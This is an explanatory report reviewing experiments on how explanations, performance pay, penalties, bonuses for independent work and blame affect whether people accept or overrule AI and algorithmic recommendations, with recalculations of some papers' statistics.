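iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a trade report on what seems to be the same experiment, describes the harm in stronger terms, saying that evaluators went against an expert panel and passed up promising ideas. It calls all 228 evaluators experienced, although about two-thirds were community screeners. DHInsights (2026) reports a similar concern in medicine. In a *Nature Medicine* study, primary care physicians and laypeople judged images of skin lesions, and explanations may have done more harm than good in some situations.

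### Will the results hold for newer models?

None of the experiments described in detail here used a leading model of late 2026. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 are long out of date, GPT-4 and GPT-4o are also old, and Qwen2.5-14B is a mid-sized model that the researchers chose partly because they could run it themselves.

Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, which changes the overall effect of a persuasive explanation. Suppose people accepted answers at the rates Kim and colleagues found, but the model was right 95% of the time instead of 50%. People who saw only sources would get 71% of questions right, and those who also saw an explanation would get 77%, even though they would catch only 23% of the model's errors instead of 32%. By the same calculation, adding an explanation to sources raises overall accuracy once the model is right more than about 57% of the time.

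Those acceptance rates would probably change with a more accurate model, because people have less reason to check it and may catch an even smaller share of its errors. Contradictions may also become a less useful warning, because a more coherent model should produce fewer obvious ones. Kim and colleagues also note that people may miss contradictions in long or technical answers. The finding that fluent reasons increase acceptance seems more likely to hold for better models, since they write at least as fluently.

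Chatbots now provide sources much more often. When Kim and colleagues prepared their materials in summer 2024, ChatGPT supplied none for their questions even with web browsing on, so they took the links from Perplexity instead. Warren and colleagues report that many commercial chatbots now provide sources, though models still often invent references. Whether this reduces overreliance will depend on how many people read the sources and whether the sources support the answer.

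Some models also write out a chain of thought, a series of steps that leads to the answer and can look like a direct record of the model's reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* treats the faithfulness of these steps as something researchers still have to test, and questions how reliable the existing tests are. A reader may be able to check each step in a mathematics problem, but in a judgment about a loan or a proposal, a longer chain may only add text. Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that extra text makes people more confident in an answer whether or not it is right.

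## Does paying people for correct answers change how they use recommendations?

Under the acceptance rule, a bonus for correct answers should make people more willing to do the work themselves when they trust their own judgment more than the model's. In experiments, these bonuses often change how people use recommendations, but the direction varies. They have led people to abandon a good formula, follow an algorithm more closely, or reject more of a chatbot's wrong answers.

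### Abandoning a good formula

Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, showed participants the grades of 20 students and asked them to predict which students had won honours. They also provided a simple formula that predicted honours from grades and was right 70% of the time. They told participants this and warned them that the formula was hard to beat. Some participants got no reward for accuracy, while others earned 10 cents a trial.

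*The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999), a review of 74 experiments on pay, describes the outcome. People without the reward generally used the formula and got 66% right, while those with the reward tended to abandon it and got 63% right. The review's summary table instead lists 70% for no reward, 64% for 10 cents a trial, and 66% for a group competing for a prize. Accuracy was lower with rewards in both versions.

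If the 10 cents was paid for each correct prediction, someone who copied the formula for all 20 students would have earned about $1.40, and someone who got 63% right would have earned $1.26.

The proposed reason is that money made people try harder, which led them to add their own judgment to a formula that did better without it. Nobody measured effort directly in this experiment, so this is an interpretation, but it is plausible because experts in law, medicine and psychiatry often predict less accurately than simple formulas. Camerer and Hogarth cite a review of nearly a hundred field studies on this point.

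The acceptance rule can produce the same result if people overestimate themselves. Suppose a participant believes she would get 75% right alone but would really get 60%. At 10 cents per correct answer, she expects her own judgment to earn half a cent more per student than the formula. If that is worth the effort of thinking about each student, she drops the formula and does worse. Without the reward, she has less reason to make that effort, so she uses the formula.

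Ashton (1990), in *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings*, found a similar pattern. Participants used three measures of financial performance to predict which of four bond ratings each company had. Bond ratings grade how safe it is to lend to a company. Some participants also had a decision aid, a score that pointed to the likely rating. In the groups with a reward, the best two of 51 participants won about $121 each in 1997 dollars. The table shows the average number of correct ratings that Camerer and Hogarth report.

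| | No prize | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Without the aid | 4.64 | 5.58 |
| With the aid | 6.38 | 6.04 |

The prize helped people who had only the financial measures and hurt people who also had the aid. The aid added 1.74 correct ratings without a prize but only 0.46 with one. People competing for the prize still did better with the aid than without it, but they seem to have used it less well than people who weren't offered a prize.

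Part of this may be a sensible response to a tournament. People who copy the aid will probably all get about the same score, so each is unlikely to win one of the two prizes. Departing from the aid lowers the expected score but raises the chance of an unusually high one. Camerer and Hogarth note that, in theory, tournaments should encourage risk-taking. Consistent with this, the variance of scores among people with the aid rose from 1.85 to 3.35 when there was a prize. But competition can't explain why people abandoned the honours formula when offered 10 cents a trial, since they weren't competing with anyone.

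Both effects are fairly small, and Camerer and Hogarth expect many of the studies in which pay hurts to be controversial. They suggest that researchers interested in incentives start by trying to replicate those studies.

### Following an algorithm more

A much larger experiment, reported in *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite. Almost 1,500 participants estimated prices with advice from an algorithm. Some received fixed pay, some earned more for better individual performance, and some competed in a tournament. The researchers told only some participants that the algorithm also incorporated human expertise.

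The abstract of Greiner and colleagues' 2024 working paper reports that people with either kind of performance pay spent longer on the task and relied more on the algorithm than people with fixed pay. *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, an earlier summary of the study, reports that performance pay also improved performance, both with and without the advice. The tournament and the individual contract had similar effects. So a tournament doesn't necessarily make people rely less on good advice, which makes the risk-taking explanation of Ashton's result less convincing as a general rule.

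Performance pay also improved price estimates made without advice, so people would probably have done better with the algorithm even if they used its advice no more skilfully. To show that pay improves the use of advice, researchers would need to find that advice improves estimates more under performance pay than under fixed pay. In Ashton's table, which allows this comparison, the prize reduced the aid's benefit. Higher average reliance also doesn't show whether people relied more on the algorithm when they should have.

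Describing the algorithm as incorporating human expertise increased people's use of its advice, especially when their pay was fixed. Perhaps people with money at stake judge the advice by how sensible it looks, so the description matters less to them. Or they may already have been relying on the algorithm more, so the description would have had less room to increase their use of it.

Pay may have had a different effect here partly because participants gave numerical estimates. Arkes and colleagues' participants had to predict either honours or no honours, so when they disagreed with the formula, they had to choose between it and their own judgment. Someone estimating a price can combine the two. Suppose her own estimates are typically off by $20 and the algorithm's by $10, and the two sets of errors are unrelated. Moving her estimates 40% of the way towards the algorithm's would reduce her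 typical error to about $12.60, and moving them 80% of the way would reduce it to about $8.90, which is better than the algorithm alone.

People generally move less than halfway towards advice, so many could improve their estimates by relying more on good advice. They can also gain by working harder on their own estimates, because a better first estimate still improves the average of that estimate and the advice. People can do both in such a task, although working harder may also make them too attached to their own estimates.

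### Rejecting a chatbot's wrong answers

In the preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven questions from versions of the Cognitive Reflection Test. People can often check an answer to these questions for themselves, and each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

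The survey included a chatbot, built on GPT-4o, that participants could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made it give and briefly justify either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each question. Three studies with a total of 1,372 participants used this design.

The first study took place in a laboratory with 359 participants, and its design included no bonus for accuracy. People with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without access got 45.8% of questions right. Those with access got 71.0% right when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. People with access were also more confident in their answers overall (77% against 65%), even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

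Study 3 added a monetary incentive for 238 of its 450 online participants. They earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and they learned after each question whether they had been right. The other 212 got neither the bonus nor the feedback. Everyone answered one randomly placed question without the chatbot.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
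| Followed right answers after consulting the chatbot | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong answers after consulting the chatbot | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Accuracy on the question without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

The accuracy figures include questions where people chose not to open the chatbot. The overreliance rates in the second row are one minus the rates at which people overrode wrong answers. Those override rates rose from 20.0% to 42.3%. People with the bonus and feedback also followed slightly more right answers, so they weren't just more suspicious of every answer. Some people counted as following a right answer may have reached it on their own.

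People chose when to consult the chatbot, and the bonus and feedback may have changed who opened it and on which questions. The percentages for following it, in the first two rows, therefore aren't strictly comparable between the two groups. The accuracy figures avoid this problem because they include everyone and the researchers assigned people to the groups at random.

Even with the bonus and feedback, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers. They got 45.5% of questions right when the chatbot was set to be wrong, compared with 64.2% without the chatbot. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave describes a good AI system as one that helps when it is right and does no harm when it is wrong, and the chatbot did not meet the second condition.

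Wrong chatbot answers seem to have reduced accuracy at least as much when people received the bonus and feedback. Setting the chatbot to be wrong lowered accuracy by about 19 percentage points in that group and about 12 in the other, because people with the bonus and feedback were much better at solving problems alone and so had more right answers to lose. Averaged over questions where the chatbot was set to be right and those where it was set to be wrong, they got 63.3% right with the chatbot available, about the same as without it. The other group got 49.6% right with the chatbot and 42.4% without it. These comparisons are rough because each person answered only one question without the chatbot.

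People who used the chatbot once or never also improved, from 44.7% to 64.6% correct. Much of the benefit therefore came from better reasoning in general rather than from handling the chatbot's answers differently.

### Money or feedback?

Study 3 combined the bonus with feedback, so it can't isolate the effect of the money. Feedback alone could have reduced overreliance. Someone who copied the chatbot's first three answers had a seven-in-eight chance of seeing at least one marked wrong. That would lower her estimate of the chatbot's accuracy and make her less inclined to accept its answers, whatever the bonus.

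People followed more of the right answers, which distrust alone wouldn't explain. They must also have become better at solving the problems or at checking the chatbot's solutions. Feedback could have caused this improvement too, since seeing a mistake may prompt people to think harder on the next question.

Among people without the decision aid in Ashton's bond-rating experiment, feedback alone raised the average number of correct ratings from 4.64 to 5.55, almost as much as the prize did. Requiring a written justification raised it to 5.31. Camerer and Hogarth expect money and feedback to work better together, since people need to know how well they are doing before they can respond usefully to a reward. If they are right, neither would have had the full effect alone. A fairer test would compare four groups: bonus only, feedback only, both, and neither.

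The distinction matters at work because employers can often offer a bonus more easily than prompt feedback. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower will repay, and she never learns whether the applicants she refused would have repaid.

Study 3 also gave participants an unusually strong reason to check, because the chatbot was wrong half the time. With a more accurate chatbot, fewer participants would probably check for the same bonus, and participants would see fewer mistakes in their feedback.

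### Does extra effort explain the difference?

One way to reconcile the experiments is to suppose that performance pay makes people work harder, and that the extra effort leads them to rely more on good recommendations they had been neglecting and less on bad ones they had been accepting.

| Experiment | Use of recommendations without performance pay | Expected effect of pay | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
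| Arkes and colleagues | Generally used a good formula | Little change, or more reliance | Less reliance, lower accuracy |
| Ashton, with the aid | Benefited greatly from the aid | Little change, or more reliance | Lower accuracy |
| Greiner and colleagues | Probably relied too little | More reliance | More reliance, better performance |
| Shaw and Nave | Accepted most wrong answers | Less reliance on wrong answers | Less reliance on wrong answers, higher accuracy |

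The two recent experiments are consistent with this, although feedback may explain much of Shaw and Nave's result. The entry for how much Greiner and colleagues' participants relied on the algorithm under fixed pay is inferred from two findings: people usually give advice too little weight, and performance improved as reliance rose.

Greater effort doesn't explain the results of the older experiments. Arkes and colleagues' participants had no better option than the formula, so working harder for pay should have led them to use it more consistently, but they used it less.

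The account works better if it also requires that effort can improve the answer. In the bat-and-ball problem, anyone can check the answer of 10 cents by adding it to the price of a $1.10 bat, which gives a total of $1.20 instead of the required $1.10. But someone who studies a student's grades for longer still can't tell whether this student is one of the 30% for whom the formula is wrong. Fok and Weld make a similar argument about verifiable explanations.

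Experiments without any recommendation support this condition. In a study by Libby and Lipe that Camerer and Hogarth describe, participants tried to remember a list of accounting controls. Those rewarded for accuracy spent about three minutes longer on the task than those paid a flat fee. The extra effort helped them recall more items (12.0 against 9.8) but hardly improved their ability to recognise the items in a new list (16.3 against 15.8).

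Effort can even make people change a method that was working. In *Learning From Feedback*, by Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues (1991), participants predicted an outcome from two pieces of information. Pay improved their accuracy under lenient scoring but reduced it when large errors were punished heavily. Camerer and Hogarth attribute the reduction to people experimenting more with their predictions when pay was combined with harsh scoring.

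A bonus can persuade people to check an answer, but they also need the skill to find the mistake. Awasthi and Pratt found that a reward cut errors on judgment problems from 44% to 21% among people who scored high on a test of "perceptual differentiation", a measure related to intelligence. Across all participants, errors fell only from 46% to 41%, although people with the reward took longer. Similarly, Shaw and Nave's participants were less likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers if they did well on a short reasoning test.

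Greiner and colleagues' result still doesn't fit this account well. People usually can't verify either a price estimate or a prediction about honours on the spot, yet pay increased reliance on the algorithm for prices and reduced reliance on the formula for honours. The chance to combine two numbers may explain the difference, and so may participants' beliefs about how the algorithm compared with their own judgment.

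Alternatively, pay may move people away from whichever option takes the least effort. The easiest option for someone with a formula or a chatbot is to copy its answer, while someone who already has a price in mind may find it easier to keep that price than to think about the algorithm's figure. Pay would then reduce reliance in the first case and increase it in the second, and accuracy would improve only where the extra effort helped.

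This idea is compatible with all four results, but it was proposed after them and nobody has tested it directly. Researchers could test it by giving everyone the same task and showing the recommendation either before or after people form their own estimate. If the idea is right, performance pay should reduce reliance when the recommendation comes first and increase it when the estimate comes first.

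Shaw and Nave's second study is a partial test of the opposite case, in which time pressure limits how much effort people can make. If limiting effort raises overreliance, people with less time should follow wrong answers more often. About half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per question. They followed 72.3% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 74.6% for people without the limit. They also followed right answers less often, 67.4% of the time compared with 80.3%.

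However, some people ran out of time, which may have hidden an increase. When Shaw and Nave combined their studies, they found that time pressure made people more likely to follow a wrong answer than to override it and answer correctly. The odds ratio was 3.19, but the estimate was very imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 9.88).

The size of the payments doesn't explain why the experiments disagree. Arkes and colleagues offered 10 cents, equal to 30 seconds' pay at $12 an hour. Shaw and Nave offered 20 cents, or a minute's pay at that rate, not counting their lottery. Ashton's prizes averaged about $4.70 per participant. The smallest and largest of these rewards were associated with poorer use of a good formula, and the middle one with better use of a chatbot. Adjusting for inflation since the 1980s wouldn't produce a clear pattern.

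Camerer and Hogarth found that, across many kinds of task, introducing performance pay changed average behaviour more often than raising an existing reward did. That pattern may not hold for a particular task, so the size of a bonus could still matter within one, as in the maze experiment that compared bonuses of $0.01 and $0.50.

The effect of paying people should also depend on how hard they already work. Many volunteers for experiments want to do well regardless of money, which Camerer and Hogarth give as one reason that incentives most often left average performance unchanged in the studies they reviewed. Bonuses also made no difference in a recent experiment on the knapsack problem, where people choose items to pack within a weight limit. For professionals such as radiologists, who have other reasons to be careful, a small bonus might make very little difference.

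People who want to do well may still not check a chatbot's answers. Shaw and Nave's laboratory participants, who worked in private cubicles at a university, followed 79.8% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 80.0% for online participants who received no bonus or feedback.

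## What happens when pay penalises some errors more or rewards independent work?

Performance pay usually rewards a right answer however a person reached it. An employer can also pay extra for right answers that people work out themselves, deduct more for mistakes, or blame people more for some mistakes than for others. A bonus for independent work makes people accept far fewer recommendations, but the evidence that it improves their decisions is weak. Heavier penalties seem to make people rely more on their own judgment, while blame for overruling the model should, in theory, make them follow its recommendations more often.

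### How large should the bonus be?

Under the acceptance rule, the effort of solving a task can make it sensible to accept a model that is less accurate than oneself. *When Thinking Pays Off* proposes a bonus, θ, to offset that effort. People earn it when they choose to solve a task themselves and get it right. As before, P_AI and P_H are the chances that the model and the person are right, γ is the reward, β is the penalty and λ is the cost of effort. Solving is now worth:

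P_H·(γ + θ) − (1 − P_H)·β − λ

The rule becomes:

accept if P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ·P_H − λ)/(γ + β)

The last term disappears when the expected bonus, θ·P_H, equals the cost of effort, λ, so the bonus is θ = λ/P_H. A person offered this bonus accepts a recommendation only if the model is at least as likely to be right as they are.

In the earlier example, someone is right 80% of the time alone, values the effort of each task at 1 cent and earns 6 cents per right answer. Without a bonus, she accepts the recommendations of a model that is right 70% of the time. A bonus of 1/0.8 = 1.25 cents for each right answer she reaches herself makes solving the task worth 4.8 cents after effort, compared with 4.2 cents for accepting, so she solves it. Her employer then pays 5.8 cents per task on average. Getting the same result by raising the ordinary reward would require more than 10 cents per right answer,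 or over 8 cents per task.

A bonus can also be too large. With a 3-cent bonus, she would solve the task herself even if the model never made a mistake, because solving would be worth 6.2 cents to her and accepting the model's answer would be worth only 6. To set the right bonus, an employer would need to know how accurate she is and how much pay would make up for her effort.

### Three ways to divide the same pay

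The paper tests the idea with 180 online participants in the United States. They had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the model's answer and its confidence, from "very low" to "very high". They could follow the model or choose to solve the task themselves, which opened a second screen where they picked a category. That screen no longer showed the model's answer they had just seen.

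The researchers chose the photographs so that the model, and people working alone, would each get about half right. The model was right and people were usually wrong on ten photographs, people were usually right and the model was wrong on another ten, and they did about equally well on the rest.

Each person in the three groups of 60 could earn at most £1.80 on top of a £1 fee. The first group got 6p for every right answer. The second got 3p for every right answer, plus a fixed bonus of 3p if they had chosen to solve. The third also got 3p for every right answer, plus a targeted bonus of 6p for solving correctly, but only on the 15 photographs where the model's confidence was below 50%.

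| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the model without solving | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Final accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the model's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people press the button to follow the model much less often. With the targeted bonus, they followed it on 10.1% of the photographs that carried a bonus and 45.2% of those that didn't.

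The fixed bonus had a loophole. Someone who chose to solve a task and then entered the model's answer earned 6p if it was right, compared with 3p for following the model directly. Some participants wrote that they solved tasks to collect the bonus even when they agreed with the model.

People can give the same answer as the model without copying it. Someone who can see that a photograph shows a dog will choose "dog" whatever the model recommends, and people who solve more tasks will match the model more often. That is why the rate was 17.3% even with no bonus. But the results for each type of photograph suggest that many people did copy the model.

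| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model right, people usually wrong** | | | |
| Followed the model | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Final accuracy | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| **People usually right, model wrong** | | | |
| Followed the model | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Final accuracy | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| **About equally good** | | | |
| Followed the model | 48.5% | 17.7% | 32.4% |
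| Final accuracy | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |

On photographs that people usually got wrong alone, participants with the fixed bonus used the button to follow the model only 29.7% of the time but still got 84.1% right. They almost certainly used the model's answers without pressing the button. Button use therefore understates how much they relied on the model, and the fall from 50.5% to 13.0% overstates how much independent work the bonus produced.

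The fixed bonus was also too generous for the effort involved. The researchers had assumed that solving a photograph would take 20 seconds. At that pace, someone who solved each one would finish 15 of the 30 and get about 7.5 right, while someone who always followed the model would finish all 30 and get 15 right. With double pay for solved answers, both would earn 45p. But people with the fixed bonus solved most of their photographs and took only about 11 seconds over each one.

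An employer could pay the bonus only when a person replaces a wrong recommendation with the right answer. People would then earn nothing extra for copying, but they would also earn nothing extra for checking a recommendation that turned out to be right. The experiment didn't test this scheme.

### Did the targeted bonus improve accuracy?

The paper reports that the targeted bonus raised accuracy from 64.3% to 65.3%, with a t-value of 5.04 and a p-value below 0.001. A t-value compares a difference with what chance alone would typically produce, and researchers usually want it to be at least 2. A one-point difference between two groups of 60 people is very unlikely to produce a t-value of 5.

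The following check isn't in the paper. The paper gives the difference as d = 0.087, meaning 0.087 of the typical spread between participants. For two equal groups of *n* people:

t = d × √(*n*/2) = 0.087 × √30 ≈ 0.48

A difference at least this large would occur by chance about 63% of the time. To get a t-value of 5.04 from the same difference, each group would need about 6,700 people.

The appendix suggests where the larger number came from. The researchers gave more weight to participants whose results were more precise, using this formula:

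weight = photographs completed / (*p* × (1 − *p*))

For accuracy, *p* is the share that the participant got right. Someone who completed 25 photographs and got 64% right has a weight of about 110, so 60 such people have a total weight of about 6,600. Treating these weights as numbers of people would give a t-value of about 5 for the targeted bonus and about 5.9 for the fixed bonus, close to the 6.01 in the paper. The paper doesn't describe its calculation in enough detail to confirm this mistake, but the match is hard to explain otherwise. Using the weights correctly, as measures of precision, gives a t-value of about 0.6 for the targeted bonus.

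The one-point gain therefore has a margin of error of roughly four points either way. The 7.4-point gain on photographs where people usually beat the model is more interesting, because the bonus was meant to help there. But its corrected t-value is only about 1.4, so confirming it would take a larger experiment.

The paper also argues that the bonus worked by directing effort, because accuracy rose significantly only on photographs where a bonus was available. But the gains were almost the same, 1.3 points with a bonus and 1.0 without, and neither would be significant after the correction.

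The changes in behaviour remain clear after correction. The corrected t-values for following the model less often are about 8.7 for the fixed bonus and 7.3 for the targeted one. For the increase in matching answers under the fixed bonus, the corrected t-value is about 9.2.

The weights distort some of the averages too. The paper reports that people with the fixed bonus followed the model 13.0% of the time overall, which is lower than the rate for any of the three types of photograph. An ordinary average can't be lower than all of its parts. The formula for reliance gives the most weight to people who almost always or almost never followed the model, and here those who almost never did seem to have counted most. Averaging the three types equally gives a reliance rate of 48.0% with no bonus, 20.9% with the fixed bonus and 32.6% with the targeted one. Accuracy averaged the same way is 64.2%,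 64.1% and 68.1% respectively. The targeted bonus may therefore have helped more than the paper's overall figure suggests, although its 3.9-point gain over no bonus is still within the margin of error.

Accuracy also doesn't account for speed. People with the targeted bonus were the most accurate, but they rated the task as more demanding and completed the fewest photographs. Multiplying accuracy by the number of photographs completed gives about 16.3 right answers per person with no bonus, 17.0 with the fixed bonus and 15.4 with the targeted one. The targeted bonus may therefore have been the worst of the three for an employer who cares about the number of right answers in a given time.

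Even a clear gain would not show that the money caused it. The bonus notice appeared exactly when the model's confidence was low, so it may have worked as a warning. Everyone could see the confidence level, but a coloured notice is harder to overlook. A fourth group that saw the same notice but was offered no extra money would show how much the payment adds.

### Heavier penalties for mistakes

Nobody in that experiment lost money for a wrong answer. In *Will You Accept the AI Recommendation?*, Wang, Lu and Yin (2022) studied what happens when people do lose money. Their 404 online participants each judged 40 borrowers. For each borrower, they saw seven facts about the person and the loan, a model's prediction of whether the borrower would default, and the model's confidence, then accepted or rejected the prediction.

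Participants started with 200 points and gained 10 for each right decision. One group lost 5 points for each wrong decision and the other lost 20. Since 400 points were worth $1, a mistake cost either 1.25 cents or 5 cents. Nobody learned during the task whether their decisions were right.

The penalty was the same whether a person accepted a wrong prediction or rejected a right one. Someone who has already formed an opinion should therefore accept whenever the model seems more likely to be right than wrong, whatever the penalty. But the penalty can affect how much effort is worthwhile. γ + β rises from 15 points to 30 in the acceptance rule, which halves the influence of effort and should make people use their own judgment more.

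Wang and colleagues looked for the formula that best predicted people's choices. Participants hadn't given their own answers first, so the researchers estimated an average person's answer from predictions that 211 other people had made without a model.

Formulas that used only the model's confidence did worse than logistic regression, a standard statistical method that also used the facts about the loan. In the best formula, the person's own opinion affects the choice in two ways. It first changes how likely the model seems to be right:

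combined odds = (odds from the model's confidence × odds from the person's own estimate)^*g*

*g* is between 0 and 1, and a lower value means people discount both sources more. Suppose the model is 80% confident, which is odds of 4 to 1, and the person would give its prediction a 60% chance of being right, or 1.5 to 1. With *g* = 0.5, the combined odds are about 2.4 to 1, or a 71% chance. Without any discount, they would be 6 to 1, or 86%.

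The person's opinion also affects the choice directly. She is more likely to accept the model's prediction if she agrees with it and less likely if she disagrees, and both effects grow with her confidence in her own answer. This formula predicted choices about as well as logistic regression but no better, so it is only a plausible description of how people decide. The researchers found no sign that participants simply repeated their previous choice, which suggests that participants judged each prediction separately.

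According to the fitted formulas, the heavier penalty made people doubt the model more in most situations and rely more on their own opinion. They became more likely to accept predictions they agreed with and less likely to accept the others, as the acceptance rule would predict. But the paper doesn't report how often each group accepted right and wrong predictions, so it is unclear whether the heavier penalty reduced overreliance or only made people more stubborn.

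The paper's conclusion that the penalty changed how people distort probabilities is also doubtful. It is based on a second exponent in the formula, which was 1.99 with the small penalty and 0.63 with the large one. In the best formula, that exponent multiplies *g*. Only the product of the two can be estimated from people's choices, so the second exponent has little meaning alone.

### Graver consequences

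Consequences can also be serious for reasons other than pay. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023) reports a framing experiment, in which researchers varied the description of a decision to compare situations with more and less serious consequences. People showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it is more reliable than the alternative, more often when the consequences were more serious. They therefore reduced their chances of success most often in the decisions that mattered most, which Filiz and colleagues call the tragedy of algorithm aversion.

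The acceptance rule can't explain this result, because under that rule higher stakes never give people a reason to reject a model that is better than they are. More serious consequences may have made participants doubt the algorithm, as the heavier penalty seems to have done in the loan experiment. Or participants may have cared about something besides the outcome, such as whether they could defend leaving a serious decision to a machine. People may also react differently to a description of serious consequences than to the consequences themselves.

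### When a mistake costs more because the model advised against it

A loan officer who lends to someone the model rated as risky will have to justify the loan if the borrower defaults. If the model had recommended the loan, she could point to the recommendation. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) analyses cases like this, in which a decision-maker is penalised more heavily for the same mistake if she made it against a recommendation.

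Suppose refusing a borrower who would have repaid costs the bank 1 unit, and lending to one who defaults costs it 4. The bank does best if the officer lends whenever the chance of default is at most:

1 / (1 + 4) = 20%

Now suppose a default costs the officer an extra 3 units in blame if the model had recommended refusal. In those cases her limit falls to:

1 / (1 + 4 + 3) = 12.5%

Suppose the model recommends refusing an applicant and the officer, after taking that recommendation into account, puts the chance of default at 15%. Lending would cost the bank 0.15 × 4 = 0.60 on average and refusing would cost it 0.85, so she should lend. But blame raises her own expected loss from lending to 0.15 × 7 = 1.05, so she refuses. The bank is then worse off by 0.25 on average, even though she judged both the applicant and the model correctly.

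The main prediction is that as the extra penalty rises, people will follow recommendations more often and their decisions will get worse or stay the same. If the penalty is high enough, they will overrule the model only when they are certain. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a recommendation can then be worse than none, because it stops people from using what they know about the case. This can't happen to an ideal decision-maker who cares only about the outcome, since she can ignore advice that doesn't help her. The effect is strongest in doubtful cases, because a loan officer who is sure that a borrower will repay doesn't expect any blame.

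People are probably blamed more for taking a bad risk than for being too cautious, since a bank sees which loans default but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. The paper similarly notes that a judge who jails a harmless defendant may face little criticism, and that a doctor who orders an unnecessary test is unlikely to be sued for malpractice. If blame is uneven in this way, people will find it harder to overrule a recommendation to play safe than one to take a risk.

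Loss aversion can have the same effect as an extra penalty from an employer. Suppose the officer compares each result with what would have happened if she had followed the recommendation, and feels losses twice as strongly as gains. In the example, she would lend at up to an 11% risk of default when the model recommends refusal and up to 33% when it recommends lending, whereas the bank would want her to use 20% in both cases.

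These results are mathematical and don't show how large the extra penalty is in any real workplace. McLaughlin and Spiess cite experiments in which people follow recommendations more closely when they see them before forming an opinion, but anchoring would explain that as well as the extra penalty would. A better test would give everyone the same recommendations and vary only the penalty for mistakes people make by going against them.

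Some remedies also follow from the model. If loan officers are afraid to overrule recommendations to refuse a loan, the system can recommend refusal only when the risk is higher. It can also give no recommendation in borderline cases, where the officer's own knowledge matters most and a recommendation is least informative. Withholding information can help someone who worries about blame, even though it would only hurt an ideal decision-maker.

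An employer could also offset the blame with a bonus for independent work, though neither paper considers the two together. Suppose that a wrong answer costs a person an extra amount *b* in blame if she worked it out herself. The bonus that leaves her with no reason to prefer the model's answer over an equally accurate one of her own is then:

θ = (λ + *b*·(1 − P_H)) / P_H

For the person who is right 80% of the time and values her effort at 1 cent, blame that is as bad for her as losing 6 cents raises the necessary bonus from 1.25 cents to 2.75. The less accurate she is, the more the blame adds, because she expects to make more mistakes. An employer that can reduce the blame directly would avoid this cost and avoid tempting her to collect the bonus by copying.

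## How do explanations and money act together?

On hard maze tasks, a larger bonus and an easily checked explanation each reduced overreliance on the AI. Nobody knows yet whether either makes the other more effective, because no one who varied both tested for it. Explanations also work only if people look at them. When looking is optional, about half of people don't look, and in one experiment, paying people for performance made them look less often.

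### A bonus and a highlighted path

In Study 4, Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 114 new participants the hard mazes from their earlier experiments. Half saw only the AI's recommendation, and half also saw its path highlighted. Everyone earned 1 cent for each correct maze in one half of the test and 50 cents in the other, in random order. The researchers gave each person both bonuses because people judge a sum of money by comparing it with a reference point. They also added a maze with a wrong recommendation to the usual 15, so each person saw four wrong recommendations, presumably two at each bonus.

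The two bonuses were far enough apart for a serious test. The AI was wrong on about one hard maze in five. If checking caught every error and always led to the right exit, it would earn a participant an average of 10 extra cents per hard maze at the larger bonus and 0.2 cents at the smaller one. At the study's basic rate of $12 an hour, 10 cents pays for 30 seconds of work and 0.2 cents for less than one second.

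| Comparison | Reduction in overreliance | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents instead of 1 cent | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |
| Highlighted path instead of none | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 |

As in Study 1, the paper doesn't state the scale of these estimates, but they are probably differences in log-odds. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong recommendation were about 2.5 times as high with the small bonus as with the large one, and about 12 times as high without the path as with it.

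Participants got no feedback during the test, so this study is better evidence about the effect of money than Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiment, which combined a bonus with feedback. But each participant was offered both bonuses, and someone who has just earned 50 cents a maze may make little effort for 1 cent. The difference could be smaller between people who see only one rate. The reported results cover only overreliance, so the larger bonus may also have led people to reject more correct recommendations.

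The paper does not test whether the two effects depend on each other. According to its appendix, the researchers fitted one statistical model with the bonus and a separate one with the explanation. Neither model includes an interaction term, which would show whether the bonus had a different effect on people who saw the path.

Even with such a test, the answer could depend on the scale. Suppose people with the small bonus and no path accept half of the wrong recommendations, and the two effects are independent in log-odds:

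| | 1 cent | 50 cents |
|---|---|---|
| No path | 50% | 28% |
| Highlighted path | 8% | 3% |

The bonus reduces the odds of overreliance by the same factor in both rows, but this is a drop of 22 percentage points without the path and only 5 with it, because the path leaves few errors to prevent.

### What people will give up for an explanation

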